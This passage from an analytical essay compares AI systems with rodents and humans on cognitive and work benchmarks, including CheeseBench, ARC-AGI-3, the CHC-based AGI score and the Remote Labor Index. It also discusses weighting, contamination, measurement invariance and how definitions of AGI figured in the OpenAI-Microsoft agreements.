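*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turns nine classic experiments with rats and mice into small worlds made of text characters. Hash signs are walls, dots are open floor, and an arrow shows the model's position and the direction it faces.

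| Experiment | What the animal has to do | Rodent reference |
|---|---|---|
| Morris water maze | Find a platform hidden under the water, using landmarks | 85% |
| Barnes maze | Find the one escape hole among decoys | 80% |
| Star maze | Reach the goal along the right corridors | 80% |
| T-maze | Choose the correct arm | 80% |
| Radial arm maze | Collect food from four of eight arms without going back to one | 70% |
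| Delayed non-match to sample | After a pause, pick the option that was not shown before | 80% |
| Operant chamber | Press the correct one of two levers | 90% |
| Shuttle box | Move to the other compartment at a signal, before a shock | 70% |
| Conditioned place preference | Spend more time in the chamber that brings reward | 75% |

The average of the nine references is 78.9%.

A model can step forward, turn left, turn right or stay where it is. It sends up to eight actions at a time, sees its last five exchanges with the world and can keep notes of up to 500 characters. The instructions are the same for all nine tasks and do not mention platforms, levers or food. The model learns only from a number that goes up or down, so it has to discover both what the task is and how to do it. Unlike a mouse, it gets instructions to maximise reward, keep track of its position and repeat whatever worked.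 It may also have read about these experiments in its training data and recognise an eight-armed maze by its shape.

| System | Average success |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.1% |
| Rodent reference | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best open model | 68.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.6% |
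| Random actions | 38.0% |
| A simple learning program | 31.2% |

Acting at random scores 38%, so the best open model is a little under three-quarters of the way from random behaviour to the rodent reference. Larger open models in the same family did no better than the small Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

The averages don't show how much scores differed between tasks. The radial arm maze requires remembering which arms one has already visited. The best open model solved it in 10% of trials, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved it every time. Bugaud concludes that the open models' trouble with memory is not a built-in limit of this kind of neural network. That seems right, because the newer models used the same interface and notes.

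The pattern reversed in the shuttle box. One open model avoided the shock in 95% of trials, but most of the leading commercial models did so in only 10 to 40%, and the best of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, did so in 60%. The simple learning program, which keeps a table of what worked in each situation, scored 100% here and zero in every maze. Bugaud suggests that the commercial models are too cautious early on and run out of steps before they learn what the signal means. Nobody has tested this explanation.

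### Whether Claude Opus 4.7 is better than a mouse

Bugaud estimated the rodent figures from published learning curves, not by testing rodents on these tasks, and converted measures such as the length of a swimming path into success rates. The animals in the original studies had 4 to 30 training sessions, while the models started with none, which puts the models at a disadvantage. Other choices are uncertain. The 70% for the shuttle box, for example, comes from rats that had exercised on a treadmill, while rats that had not exercised reached only about 53%. Bugaud calls the references order-of-magnitude figures, so a lead of eight points over one of them does not mean much.

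Some tasks also change when they are converted to text. In the Morris water maze, the animal cannot see the platform and has to work out its position from landmarks. CheeseBench marks the platform with a symbol on the map, so a short program that reads the map and computes a path to the symbol succeeds every time, without learning anything about the place. The star maze also has a visible marker. A good score on these two tasks may therefore reflect map reading rather than the skill the original experiments were meant to measure.

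The scoring also favours high results. Each model tried every task in three views (a map from above, a cropped map centred on the model, and a rough first-person picture drawn with text characters), and only the best of the three counts. Bugaud reports that using only the map from above lowers scores by roughly 5 to 15 points. Opus 4.7 would fall below the rodent reference if it lost more than 7.8 points.

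Picking each model's best view raises scores even when the views make no difference. The commercial models mostly had ten trials per view. A model with a true success rate of 70% in all three views will usually score above 70% in at least one by luck, and its best score will average about 82%, which is higher than the rodent reference. With 50 trials per view, which is typical of the open models, the same model's best score would average only about 75%, so the gap between commercial and open models is probably somewhat exaggerated too.

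The overall score comes from only 90 trials, ten for each of nine tasks. Opus 4.7 succeeded in 78 of them, and a rodent at the reference level would succeed in 71. Chance could shift the model's score by up to about seven points in either direction.

The interface affects the score at least as much. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 20% when it had to send 16 actions at a time and 57% when it saw only its most recent exchange. Asking it to reason step by step lowered its score. Bugaud therefore treats the result as measuring the model and its interface together. But some of this variation is probably noise, since the model scored 31.1%, 45.9% and 46.7% in separate runs with what appear to be the same default settings.

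CheeseBench supports a smaller claim, that the best commercial models of early 2026 can discover what is rewarded in an unfamiliar text world and remember where they have been in it, while GPT-4.1 and the open models are much worse at this. The difference between 10% and 100% on the radial arm maze is too large for luck or the choice of view to explain. It is less clear whether the same models could navigate using pictures. The open models did worse with images than with text, but Bugaud attributes this to the poor quality of the images.

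### Real mice and trained agents on matched tasks

In a few experiments, researchers have designed one task for both animals and programs, so they don't have to estimate how an animal would do. In *Of Mice and Machines*, Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) put eight thirsty mice, one at a time, in a six-sided arena with obstacles and water on the far side. A robot hunted the mouse and, if the robot got close enough, blew a puff of air at it. A trained agent did the task in a simulated copy of the arena. It gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for being caught, and it could see the robot only when nothing blocked its view.

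The mice and the agent reached the goal uncaught at similar rates, 86% of runs for the mice and about 80% for the agent, but they behaved very differently. The mice waited near the entrance, kept to the walls and visited 77% of the arena, while the agent headed straight for the goal and covered 21%. One puff of air was enough to make the mice avoid the robot from then on, whereas the agent usually needed several.

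Han and colleagues describe the agent as lacking an instinct for self-preservation. A simpler explanation is that the agent did what its points rewarded. They set the penalty equal to the reward because both water and air puffs are mild, but nobody knows how mice weigh one against the other. Their follow-up fits this reading. They multiplied the penalty by 200 when the agent replayed bad experiences in training, and also discouraged it from entering situations where its choice of action made a big difference. The revised agent took about 14 steps per run, as the mice did, instead of 7. It also paused near the start in 32% of runs, compared with 28% for the mice and none for the original agent.

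The difference in learning speed is harder to explain away, although the comparison is not fair. Han and colleagues point out that mice inherit a fear of predators from millions of years of evolution, while the agent's network started untrained. GPT-4's training text includes material about predators, so they also tested it in a small number of runs. It wrote that it was "moving cautiously towards the goal" and then entered the arena as recklessly as the trained agent. If they had only asked GPT-4 to describe a sensible plan, they would have missed this mismatch between what it wrote and what it did.

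Guimarães, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and Mice Navigate Mazes Alike. Can AI Beat Them?*, used a branching maze that mice had explored in complete darkness in an earlier study. People explored a virtual version in which they could see only a step or two ahead. In an hour, the mice collected 18.6 rewards on average and the people 16.4, and about 30% of each group had a sudden insight after which they took much better routes. Two AI agents, a small reinforcement learner and OpenAI's o1-mini, received only a description of their immediate surroundings, and neither found any rewards.

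Guimarães and colleagues then gave both agents their coordinates and the direction they were facing, which animals can estimate from their own movements. The small learner found the best route after 100,000 steps, which took one minute on a graphics chip. The language model collected a few rewards in 600 steps before it ran out of room for its history. Those steps took about seven hours and cost about 15 dollars. Whether the mouse or the learner is quicker depends on whether one counts steps or minutes. Counting steps measures how much experience each one needs, which is closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence.

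Trained agents do better in the Mouse vs. AI competition, held at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. On the competition's website, the organisers invited people to build an agent that could "outcompete a mouse". *Mouse vs. AI* (Schneider, Canzano and colleagues, 2025) describes the set-up. A mouse with its head held still runs on a treadmill surrounded by screens showing a virtual landscape of trees, grass and moving shadows. It has five seconds to reach a grey target that barely stands out from its surroundings. The agents get the same landscape as small grey images. They train in clear conditions and in fog, then face three further disturbances that their makers have not seen. Half of the score is the average success rate across the disturbed conditions, and the other half is the success rate in the worst condition.

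*Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* (Pham, Dao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning agent scored 95.4%, with 94% success in its worst condition. Expert mice routinely succeed in more than 70% of trials. The agent very probably reaches the target more reliably than the mice, although the two figures are calculated differently. It trained for 1.75 million steps on this one task, whereas the mice needed about 13 sessions and used eyes and brains that also serve for everything else a mouse does. The winning network was very simple, with two layers for processing images. A network with 24 layers scored only 66% because it was fitted too closely to its training conditions.

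The competition's second track measured how well an agent's internal activity predicted the activity of neurons in the mice's visual cortex. Pham and colleagues also won this track, but with a different network, which had 16 image-processing layers and about twelve times as many parameters. The network that did the mouse's task best was therefore not the one that best predicted activity in the mouse's brain. Two systems can do equally well on a task without solving it in the same way, and their performance may well differ when the task changes.

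Mice still do better than computers on some matched tasks. In *PacMouse* (2025), a mouse is placed at a single junction with four arms, and motorised gates open and close so that the junction can represent every point in a hidden network of paths. Landmarks and a sense of distance don't help, so the mouse has to learn the network itself. The mice often did better than simple computer strategies on the same problem, though that is a lower bar than beating the best available agent.

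### From separate abilities to an overall level

Matched experiments can settle claims about one ability at a time. A trained agent can reach a target through fog more reliably than expert mice, and mice can learn from one bad experience what an agent learns from several. Neither finding makes the other less important. The claims also apply only to particular systems. The agent that outperforms mice in fog cannot read a maze drawn in text, and none of these studies tested Claude Opus 4.7 on the task with the robot.

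The total score again depends on how the tasks are weighted. CheeseBench counts its nine tasks equally, so the shuttle box, which tests whether the subject learns to avoid a shock, makes up 11% of the total. If Opus 4.7 scored 40% on it, the top of the range for most commercial models, it must have averaged 92.5% on the other eight tasks, where the rodent reference is 80%. The rodents would then have the higher total if the shuttle box counted for more than about 29%. If Opus 4.7 scored only 10%, that threshold would fall to about 21%. There is no obvious reason to prefer a weight of 11% to one of 30%, and the higher weight could be defended on the grounds that an animal that is slow to learn what hurts it may not survive to use its other abilities.

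The choice of tasks also matters, because all nine come from experiments suited to rodents and none involves the body. Rodent experiments also provide little evidence about the cats and dogs in LeCun's comparison, unless one accepts Macphail's view that rodents, cats and dogs do not differ in intelligence.

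## Human cognitive tests given to AI systems

Rodent tasks leave out most of what people mean by human-level intelligence, including language, mathematics and general knowledge. Psychologists have tested these abilities in people for more than a century, so AI researchers can borrow the tests and the list of abilities worth testing. They still have to decide how much weight to give each ability, and whether a test designed for people measures the same thing in a machine.

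### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model

The usual list of human cognitive abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as working out the rule behind a series or scanning a picture for a target. The middle layer groups these into broad abilities such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. The general factor is at the top, although Horn never accepted its place there.

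Psychologists formed the groups using correlations between people's test scores. For example, people who are good at repeating a list of digits backwards tend to be good at other tasks that require holding information in mind, so these all count as tests of working memory. CHC theory combines over a century of such analyses. Nearly all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to one person at a time now follow it, whether or not their publishers say so.

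### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors published in October 2025, bases a score for AI systems on CHC theory. The co-authors include Gary Marcus and Kevin McGrew, one of the psychologists behind the theory. The score covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10%. Under the paper's definition, a system that scores 100% matches a well-educated adult and counts as AGI.

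| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information in mind | 2% | 4% |
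| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge without making things up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Each ability is divided into narrower parts. General knowledge, for example, has five parts worth 2% each, with questions such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe the tasks but do not supply a fixed set of questions, so anyone can assess a model by hand with new ones. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but two assessors may give the same model different scores.

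GPT-5's 57% is a share of the available points, not a percentile, so it does not mean that GPT-5 outperforms 57% of adults. Not every well-educated adult would score 100% either, because the list includes calculus and keeping a musical beat, and many graduates have forgotten calculus or never learned to keep a beat. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind name this work among the earlier attempts that, in their view, lack robust comparisons with human performance.

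The score also has a ceiling on each ability, so it can show where a system falls short of people but not how far it exceeds them. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so a model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher in mathematics.

### Other ways to add up the same results

GPT-5's total depends heavily on its zero for long-term memory storage. If that ability is left out, GPT-5 has 57 of the remaining 90 points, or 63%. If it counts double, the total falls to 57 out of 110, or 52%. Scoring by the weakest ability gives both GPT-5 and GPT-4 zero, which hides all the progress between the two models.

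The choice of abilities also weights the total. GPT-5 scores 29 out of 30 on the three abilities that schools teach (general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics), but 28 out of 70, or 40%, on the other seven. A list with fewer school subjects would have given it a much lower total.

The ranking of the two models is more reliable than either model's total score. GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on every ability and higher on seven of them, so no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead.

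How much the zero should matter depends on what one wants to know. A system's weakest ability is a reasonable guide to whether it can work independently, but a poor guide to how well it reasons. An LLM's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it can use what is in the current conversation but does not learn from it permanently. Henry Molaison had a similar problem. After brain surgery in 1953, he could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events, yet he still scored above average on IQ tests, and few would say that he had no general intelligence. But he needed care for the rest of his life, and an AI system that has to be told everything again each day would also struggle to work independently.

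As of August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 is now well behind the leading models, so its score of 57% does not measure the level of current AI.

### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

The framework that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 divides cognition into ten faculties and has no total score. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

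Testers would give a system many tasks for each faculty, in different formats and with an independent check on the results. They would give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then calculate what share of those people the system beats. The result would be ten percentiles, one for each faculty. This avoids the main ambiguity of the AGI score, because each percentile compares the system with an actual group of people.

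The two frameworks also divide the mind differently. DeepMind's treats factual knowledge as only one part of memory and has no separate faculty for mathematics. It does have separate faculties for metacognition and attention, which are not among the ten abilities in the AGI score. Averaging DeepMind's faculties equally would therefore give GPT-5's factual knowledge and mathematical ability less weight than the AGI score does.

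Burnell and colleagues expect a system that is below the human median on any faculty to struggle with at least some real-world work. This is plausible, since a system that cannot plan will probably fail at long projects. Psychologists have evidence of how each faculty relates to people's performance outside the laboratory, but Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to show this for AI systems.

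Burnell and colleagues describe how to measure an AI system against people, but the three profiles in their paper are of hypothetical systems, so it does not show how any real system compares. They found large gaps in the existing tests, particularly for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests were public and so likely to be in training data.

### Chollet's definition and the first ARC puzzles

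A system can do well on most of these tests using what it already knows. François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, wanted a test on which existing knowledge would help little. In 2019 he introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A simple rule might be to fill every enclosed area with yellow.

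The puzzles rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist and that one shape can be inside another. People pick these up very early, so schooling should give nobody much of an advantage. Chollet's definition requires controlling for prior experience in this way, because a test-taker who learns a skill quickly might just have started with more relevant experience.

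According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), scores rose slowly at first. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written rules. Larger language models made little difference. In late 2024, models that reason before answering appeared, and the best competition entry reached 53.5%. The foundation then released ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles take people about five minutes on average instead of 30 seconds. The winning entry in 2025 scored 24%. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in December 2026 and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. Chen's system ran on open-source AI without internet access, according to the team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

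Human scores on these puzzles depend heavily on who is tested. Two testers solved 97% and 98% of the original private puzzles, and together they solved every one. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* contrasts this with a study of 1,729 people recruited online, who averaged 64% on the harder of two public sets. Ten of them tried each puzzle, and at least one succeeded on 99% of them. The human score on the same puzzles can therefore be given as 64% or 99%, depending on whether it refers to the average participant or the best of ten. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation kept puzzles that at least two people had solved in two attempts or fewer, which shows that some people can solve them but not that most can.

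### ARC-AGI-3 and the jump from 1% to 100%

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, can press a few keys or select a cell, and must work out what the keys do and what counts as winning. The games avoid letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had predicted that this format would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn.

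The score for each level is

(h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI system took and h is the number taken by a fairly typical person among those who finished the level. If the person needed 10 actions and the AI needed 20, the AI scores 25%. If it needed 100, it scores 1%. There is a small bonus for beating the person, and later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth only 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

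At the launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, with 0.5%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, released soon after, also stayed below 1%. The models were far behind people, but the scoring formula somewhat exaggerates their failure, and the figures gave many readers the impression that AI could do nothing in the games. A model that finished the first level of every five-level game, using three times as many actions as the person, would score (1/3)² × 1/15, or 0.7%.

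They did not stay there for long. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for the new model under the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% when it could keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next. It used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. The December results that Faisal gives show the same gap between setups:

| Model | Standard setup | With earlier reasoning kept |
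|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The foundation said a system would beat the benchmark by matching human efficiency across the private games on first contact. GPT-6 Astra appears to have done so on the 55 private games that the foundation uses to test commercial models. In March, *ARC-AGI-3* had described highly efficient adaptation by machines as still well out of reach. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation called its data from 458 participants "the receipt" for its claim that AGI had not arrived. The data no longer supports that claim, at least on efficiency in these games.

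It is less clear whether Astra learns as efficiently as a person in Chollet's full sense. The score counts moves in the game but not thinking. Under the standard setup, Astra's run cost about 26,000 dollars, or roughly 475 dollars per game. Most people who solve these games finish them in minutes. Letting Astra think harder lowered the cost because it then needed fewer moves. At medium effort, it scored only 38.6% and cost 48,000 dollars. The score also leaves out everything the model learned in training, although Chollet's definition takes account of earlier experience. People have read far less than an LLM, but they have handled objects since childhood and have often played video games for years.

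The human standard is also uneven. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept the game if at least two of them finished it. Many games had six or more finishers, but "humans can solve 100%" again describes people collectively. The efficiency standard is also based only on people who finished the level. A person picked at random might therefore score well below 100%.

The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4, which will test the invention of new ideas, in early 2027. Critics could object that this keeps changing the standard AI has to meet. The foundation itself says that the series measures the remaining gap between AI and people, and that this gap is a moving target by definition. ARC-AGI is good for finding weaknesses in AI but bad for estimating how AI compares with people overall, because its designers look for tasks that people can do and AI can't. By this method, AI would appear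 to lag behind people until no such tasks were left.

### Easy questions and consistent answers

Two other benchmarks use tasks that people find easy but that don't require learning a new game. One of them, BabyVision, from January 2026, tests basic visual skills that children develop before they learn much language. When the benchmark was released, the best model got about half the questions right, compared with 94% for adults.

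*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants of the same problem.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required correct answers on every variant in a family across repeated tries, the same five averaged 85.8%. The best of them reached 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra. Scores fell sharply for the weakest models. One of them solved nearly every family at least once in several tries but solved fewer than one in five consistently.

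This rule lowers the score of any model that makes occasional errors. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes errors at random will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The drop to 86% among the best models is therefore not evidence that they are especially weak on variants. A person who misreads one picture in thirty would lose about as much. The result still matters because someone who hands over a routine job needs it done correctly every time and cannot keep the best of several attempts.

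The way the questions were chosen also makes the models look worse than they would on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues wrote each family around a first question that at least one of five models from spring 2026 had answered wrongly at least once in four tries. They also required "shock value", meaning that a failure had to look absurd in a model with such impressive abilities elsewhere. A 3% error rate on these questions therefore does not imply the same rate on ordinary simple tasks.

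Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text. A model that has misread the neon sign cannot correct the mistake by reasoning further from its misreading. GPT-5's score of 4 out of 10 for visual processing, the BabyVision scores and the first-person tests in SPACE all fit this pattern, although the models differ in age. Vision seems to have remained a weakness relative to people even as the models became very strong at mathematics.

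### Questions that the models have seen before

If a model's training data included the test questions or their answers, which researchers call contamination, a high score may show only that the model memorized them. The simple remedy is to keep the questions private, as the ARC Prize Foundation does.

Keeping test questions private does not stop a developer from training on similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer can have a model invent puzzles in the style of the public ones and solve them, then check the solutions automatically and train the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, the private ones may be effectively familiar to the model, even though it has never seen them. The foundation believes that something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, by accident or on purpose. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, it presented the grids as plain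 numbers and did not mention ARC or colours in the instructions. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code.

This is good evidence that Gemini 3 had trained on ARC material, but it does not show how much of its score came from that training. A student who has worked through a hundred sample papers will also do better in an exam. The student's result is legitimate, but it is weaker evidence of how they would handle something unfamiliar. Gignac and Szodorai describe this as the difference between expertise and intelligence.

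For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation kept the private games secret and also made them unlike the public ones. It checked that each game was new by testing whether one short program could solve two of them. These differences make narrow practice less useful, but developers could still have trained models on unfamiliar games in general during the five months between the launch and Astra's result. A model that became good at unfamiliar games this way would have acquired much of what the test is supposed to measure. The remaining objection would be that the skill may not extend beyond games.

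### Whether a test measures the same thing in machines and people

A test has measurement invariance across two groups if subjects with the same ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. In symbols,

P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

A mathematics test written in English lacks this property if some of the people taking it are still learning English. They will score lower than native speakers who are equally good at mathematics, so the same score indicates a different level of mathematical ability in each group.

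The difference can be far larger between people and machines. Someone who can repeat twelve digits after hearing them once has an exceptional working memory. A chatbot can repeat hundreds because the list stays in its input while it answers, as though the person could keep looking at the page. Its score therefore reflects copying rather than working memory. In a milder example, Burnell and colleagues note that an LLM receives text directly and doesn't have to recognize letters by eye, which they describe as an easier version of reading.

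Psychologists check for invariance by fitting the same statistical model to both groups. They examine whether each test is related to the underlying ability with the same strength in both groups, and whether people of equal ability in the two groups get equal scores on it. This requires a large sample of each group. Applying the method to AI raises the same problem as looking for general factors, because language models are not a natural population. A new kind of language model could also behave differently from all those in the sample.

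The CHC model is open to criticism here because its categories come from correlations among people, which show which abilities go together in human brains. The model treats mathematics and visual processing as separate abilities, but people who are excellent at one are seldom very bad at the other. GPT-5, however, got full marks for mathematics and less than half marks for visual processing. The categories may still be a useful checklist for machines, but there is little reason to expect a machine's score on one part of a category to predict its score on the rest.

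Burnell and colleagues partly answer this objection with a framework that deliberately considers only what a system can do, not how it does it. A machine that can repeat 500 digits counts as able to do so, whatever process it uses. They would also test each faculty with several kinds of task, so that a trick that works on one format does not determine the whole score. This is reasonable if testers only want to know how a system performs on the tasks they have given it. But they usually want to predict its performance on other tasks, and that prediction depends on the test measuring the same thing in humans and AI systems.

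An entry on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 shows how inferring wider abilities from a test score can fail. According to Faisal, a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69%. The previous year's winning score was 24%, although on a different set of puzzles. A person who solved a third of these puzzles could also hold a conversation, follow a recipe and find the way home. There is no reason to expect the same abilities from a network thousands of times smaller than a leading LLM.

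### IQ scores for chatbots

The same problem explains why IQ scores for AI are so hard to interpret. An IQ score compares a person with others of the same age:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (score − average) / standard deviation

If 30-year-olds get 30 questions right on average, with a standard deviation of 6, a 30-year-old who gets 42 right has an IQ of 130 and is in the top 2 to 3%. A chatbot that gets 42 right would also score 130 if compared with 30-year-olds. But older adults do worse on average on tests of unfamiliar reasoning, so the same 42 answers would give a 75-year-old a higher IQ, and a chatbot has no age to determine which average to use.

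IQ tests do have something that most AI benchmarks lack, namely a large and carefully chosen human sample. A chatbot with a score of 130 really has outperformed most of those people on those questions, provided the questions were new to it. (Many IQ questions have leaked online, and psychologists would not trust a person's score either if the person had studied them beforehand.)

An IQ of 130 is informative about a person because it predicts performance on tasks outside the test. The same score does not support that inference for an AI system. A person who scored 130 could almost certainly count the coffee mugs in a picture, but several leading models have made mistakes of that sort while doing mathematics that few people could follow. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against judging general intelligence from a single excellent result, and their warning applies especially to IQ, which is a single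 number.

### Memory and tools as part of the system

Testers also have to decide which parts of an AI system to test. A modern system may include a language model, a search engine, a place to keep notes and a program that decides what the model sees at each step. Researchers call the software around the model a harness. Burnell and colleagues would test the system as a whole, with its built-in tools, partly because companies often do not reveal how the parts fit together. They admit that, under this approach, a model becomes more intelligent when someone builds a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

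ARC-AGI-3 provides the best evidence of how much this matters. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had designed after studying a few of the public games. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness evidently contained strategies that suited some games and not others, so its designers deserve much of the credit for the 97.1%. For that reason, the foundation keeps such results off its official leaderboard.

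OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) examines why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at simple games. Under the official setup, the model lost its earlier reasoning between moves. OpenAI let it keep that reasoning and turned on compaction, which condenses a long history so that the model can continue to use it. GPT-5.6 Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

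These settings contain no advice about the games. They keep the model's recent reasoning available to it, just as the human players could remember theirs. The higher scores therefore seem fairer for comparisons with people, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% seems more appropriate than its 70.3%. The standard setup is more useful for comparing different companies' models because it treats them all alike.

The same decision affects the AGI score. *A Definition of AGI* gives GPT-5 a score of zero for long-term memory storage, but a system that writes notes during one task and consults them weeks later can retain new information. If the claim is that the system can do a job that requires remembering, the notes should count as long as the people in the comparison can take notes too, since an employer would hardly mind them. They should not count toward a claim that the model itself remembers like a human,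 just as a psychologist would not allow a notebook in a memory test.

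## Evidence from paid work and research results

Some definitions of human-level AI use a list of jobs instead of a list of mental abilities. Similarly, an employer who hires a bookkeeper wants correct accounts and cares little how many digits the bookkeeper can repeat from memory. Judging the work directly avoids the question of whether a test measures the same thing in people and machines, but someone still has to choose the work and decide how much each piece of it counts.

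### Definitions based on work

Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers, proposed an "employment test" in 2005. As quoted by the Foresight Institute, the test requires AI programs to be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and measures progress by the fraction of those jobs they can do. Nilsson's lecture slides list receptionists, financial examiners, computer programmers and housekeeping cleaners, so the test includes physical work. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) describes it as more demanding than Goertzel's "robot college student test", in which a robot enrols at a university, takes the same classes as other students and gets a degree. That seems right, since a person with a degree cannot do most jobs. But Nilsson wrote of programs in the plural, so a large enough collection of narrow programs might pass without any of them being general.

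OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard is stricter than Nilsson's because it requires systems to outperform people and to work on their own, but looser because it covers only "most" work. The charter does not specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages. Which work is economically valuable also changes over time, partly because of automation. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the electronic calculator, which took over the work of human calculators but could not do the jobs those people took next.

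### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, one of its main shareholders, once gave the definition of AGI financial consequences. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the clause to 2019, when OpenAI offered Microsoft a licence to its "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. The charter's wording was too vague to settle a dispute over whether that had happened. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 on a different test, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

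Profit is a poor measure of intelligence. A narrow product can earn large profits, and a highly capable system can lose money if competitors sell something similar for less. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. According to Microsoft (2025), OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified that AGI had been achieved. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one, so neither was a suitable judge.

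Under the current terms, which date from April 2026, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison and The Decoder both conclude that the AGI clause is gone.

Just over four months later, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman launched GPT-6 Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". techtrenches.dev's *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, which relies on reporting by Axios, reports that Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said that it no longer triggered anything in a contract. Six months earlier, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel. The charter still had its old definition of AGI, and the launch materials did not show that Astra met it.

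### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) comes closer than any contract to testing the charter's definition. Mazeika and colleagues, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them through the freelance platform Upwork. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation, product design, audio and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the averages were 28.9 hours and $633. For each project, an AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work.

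Three people independently compare the AI's files with the professional's version and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as equally good. Each judgement took about 11 minutes on average. The automation rate is the share of projects that a majority of the judges accept.

| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
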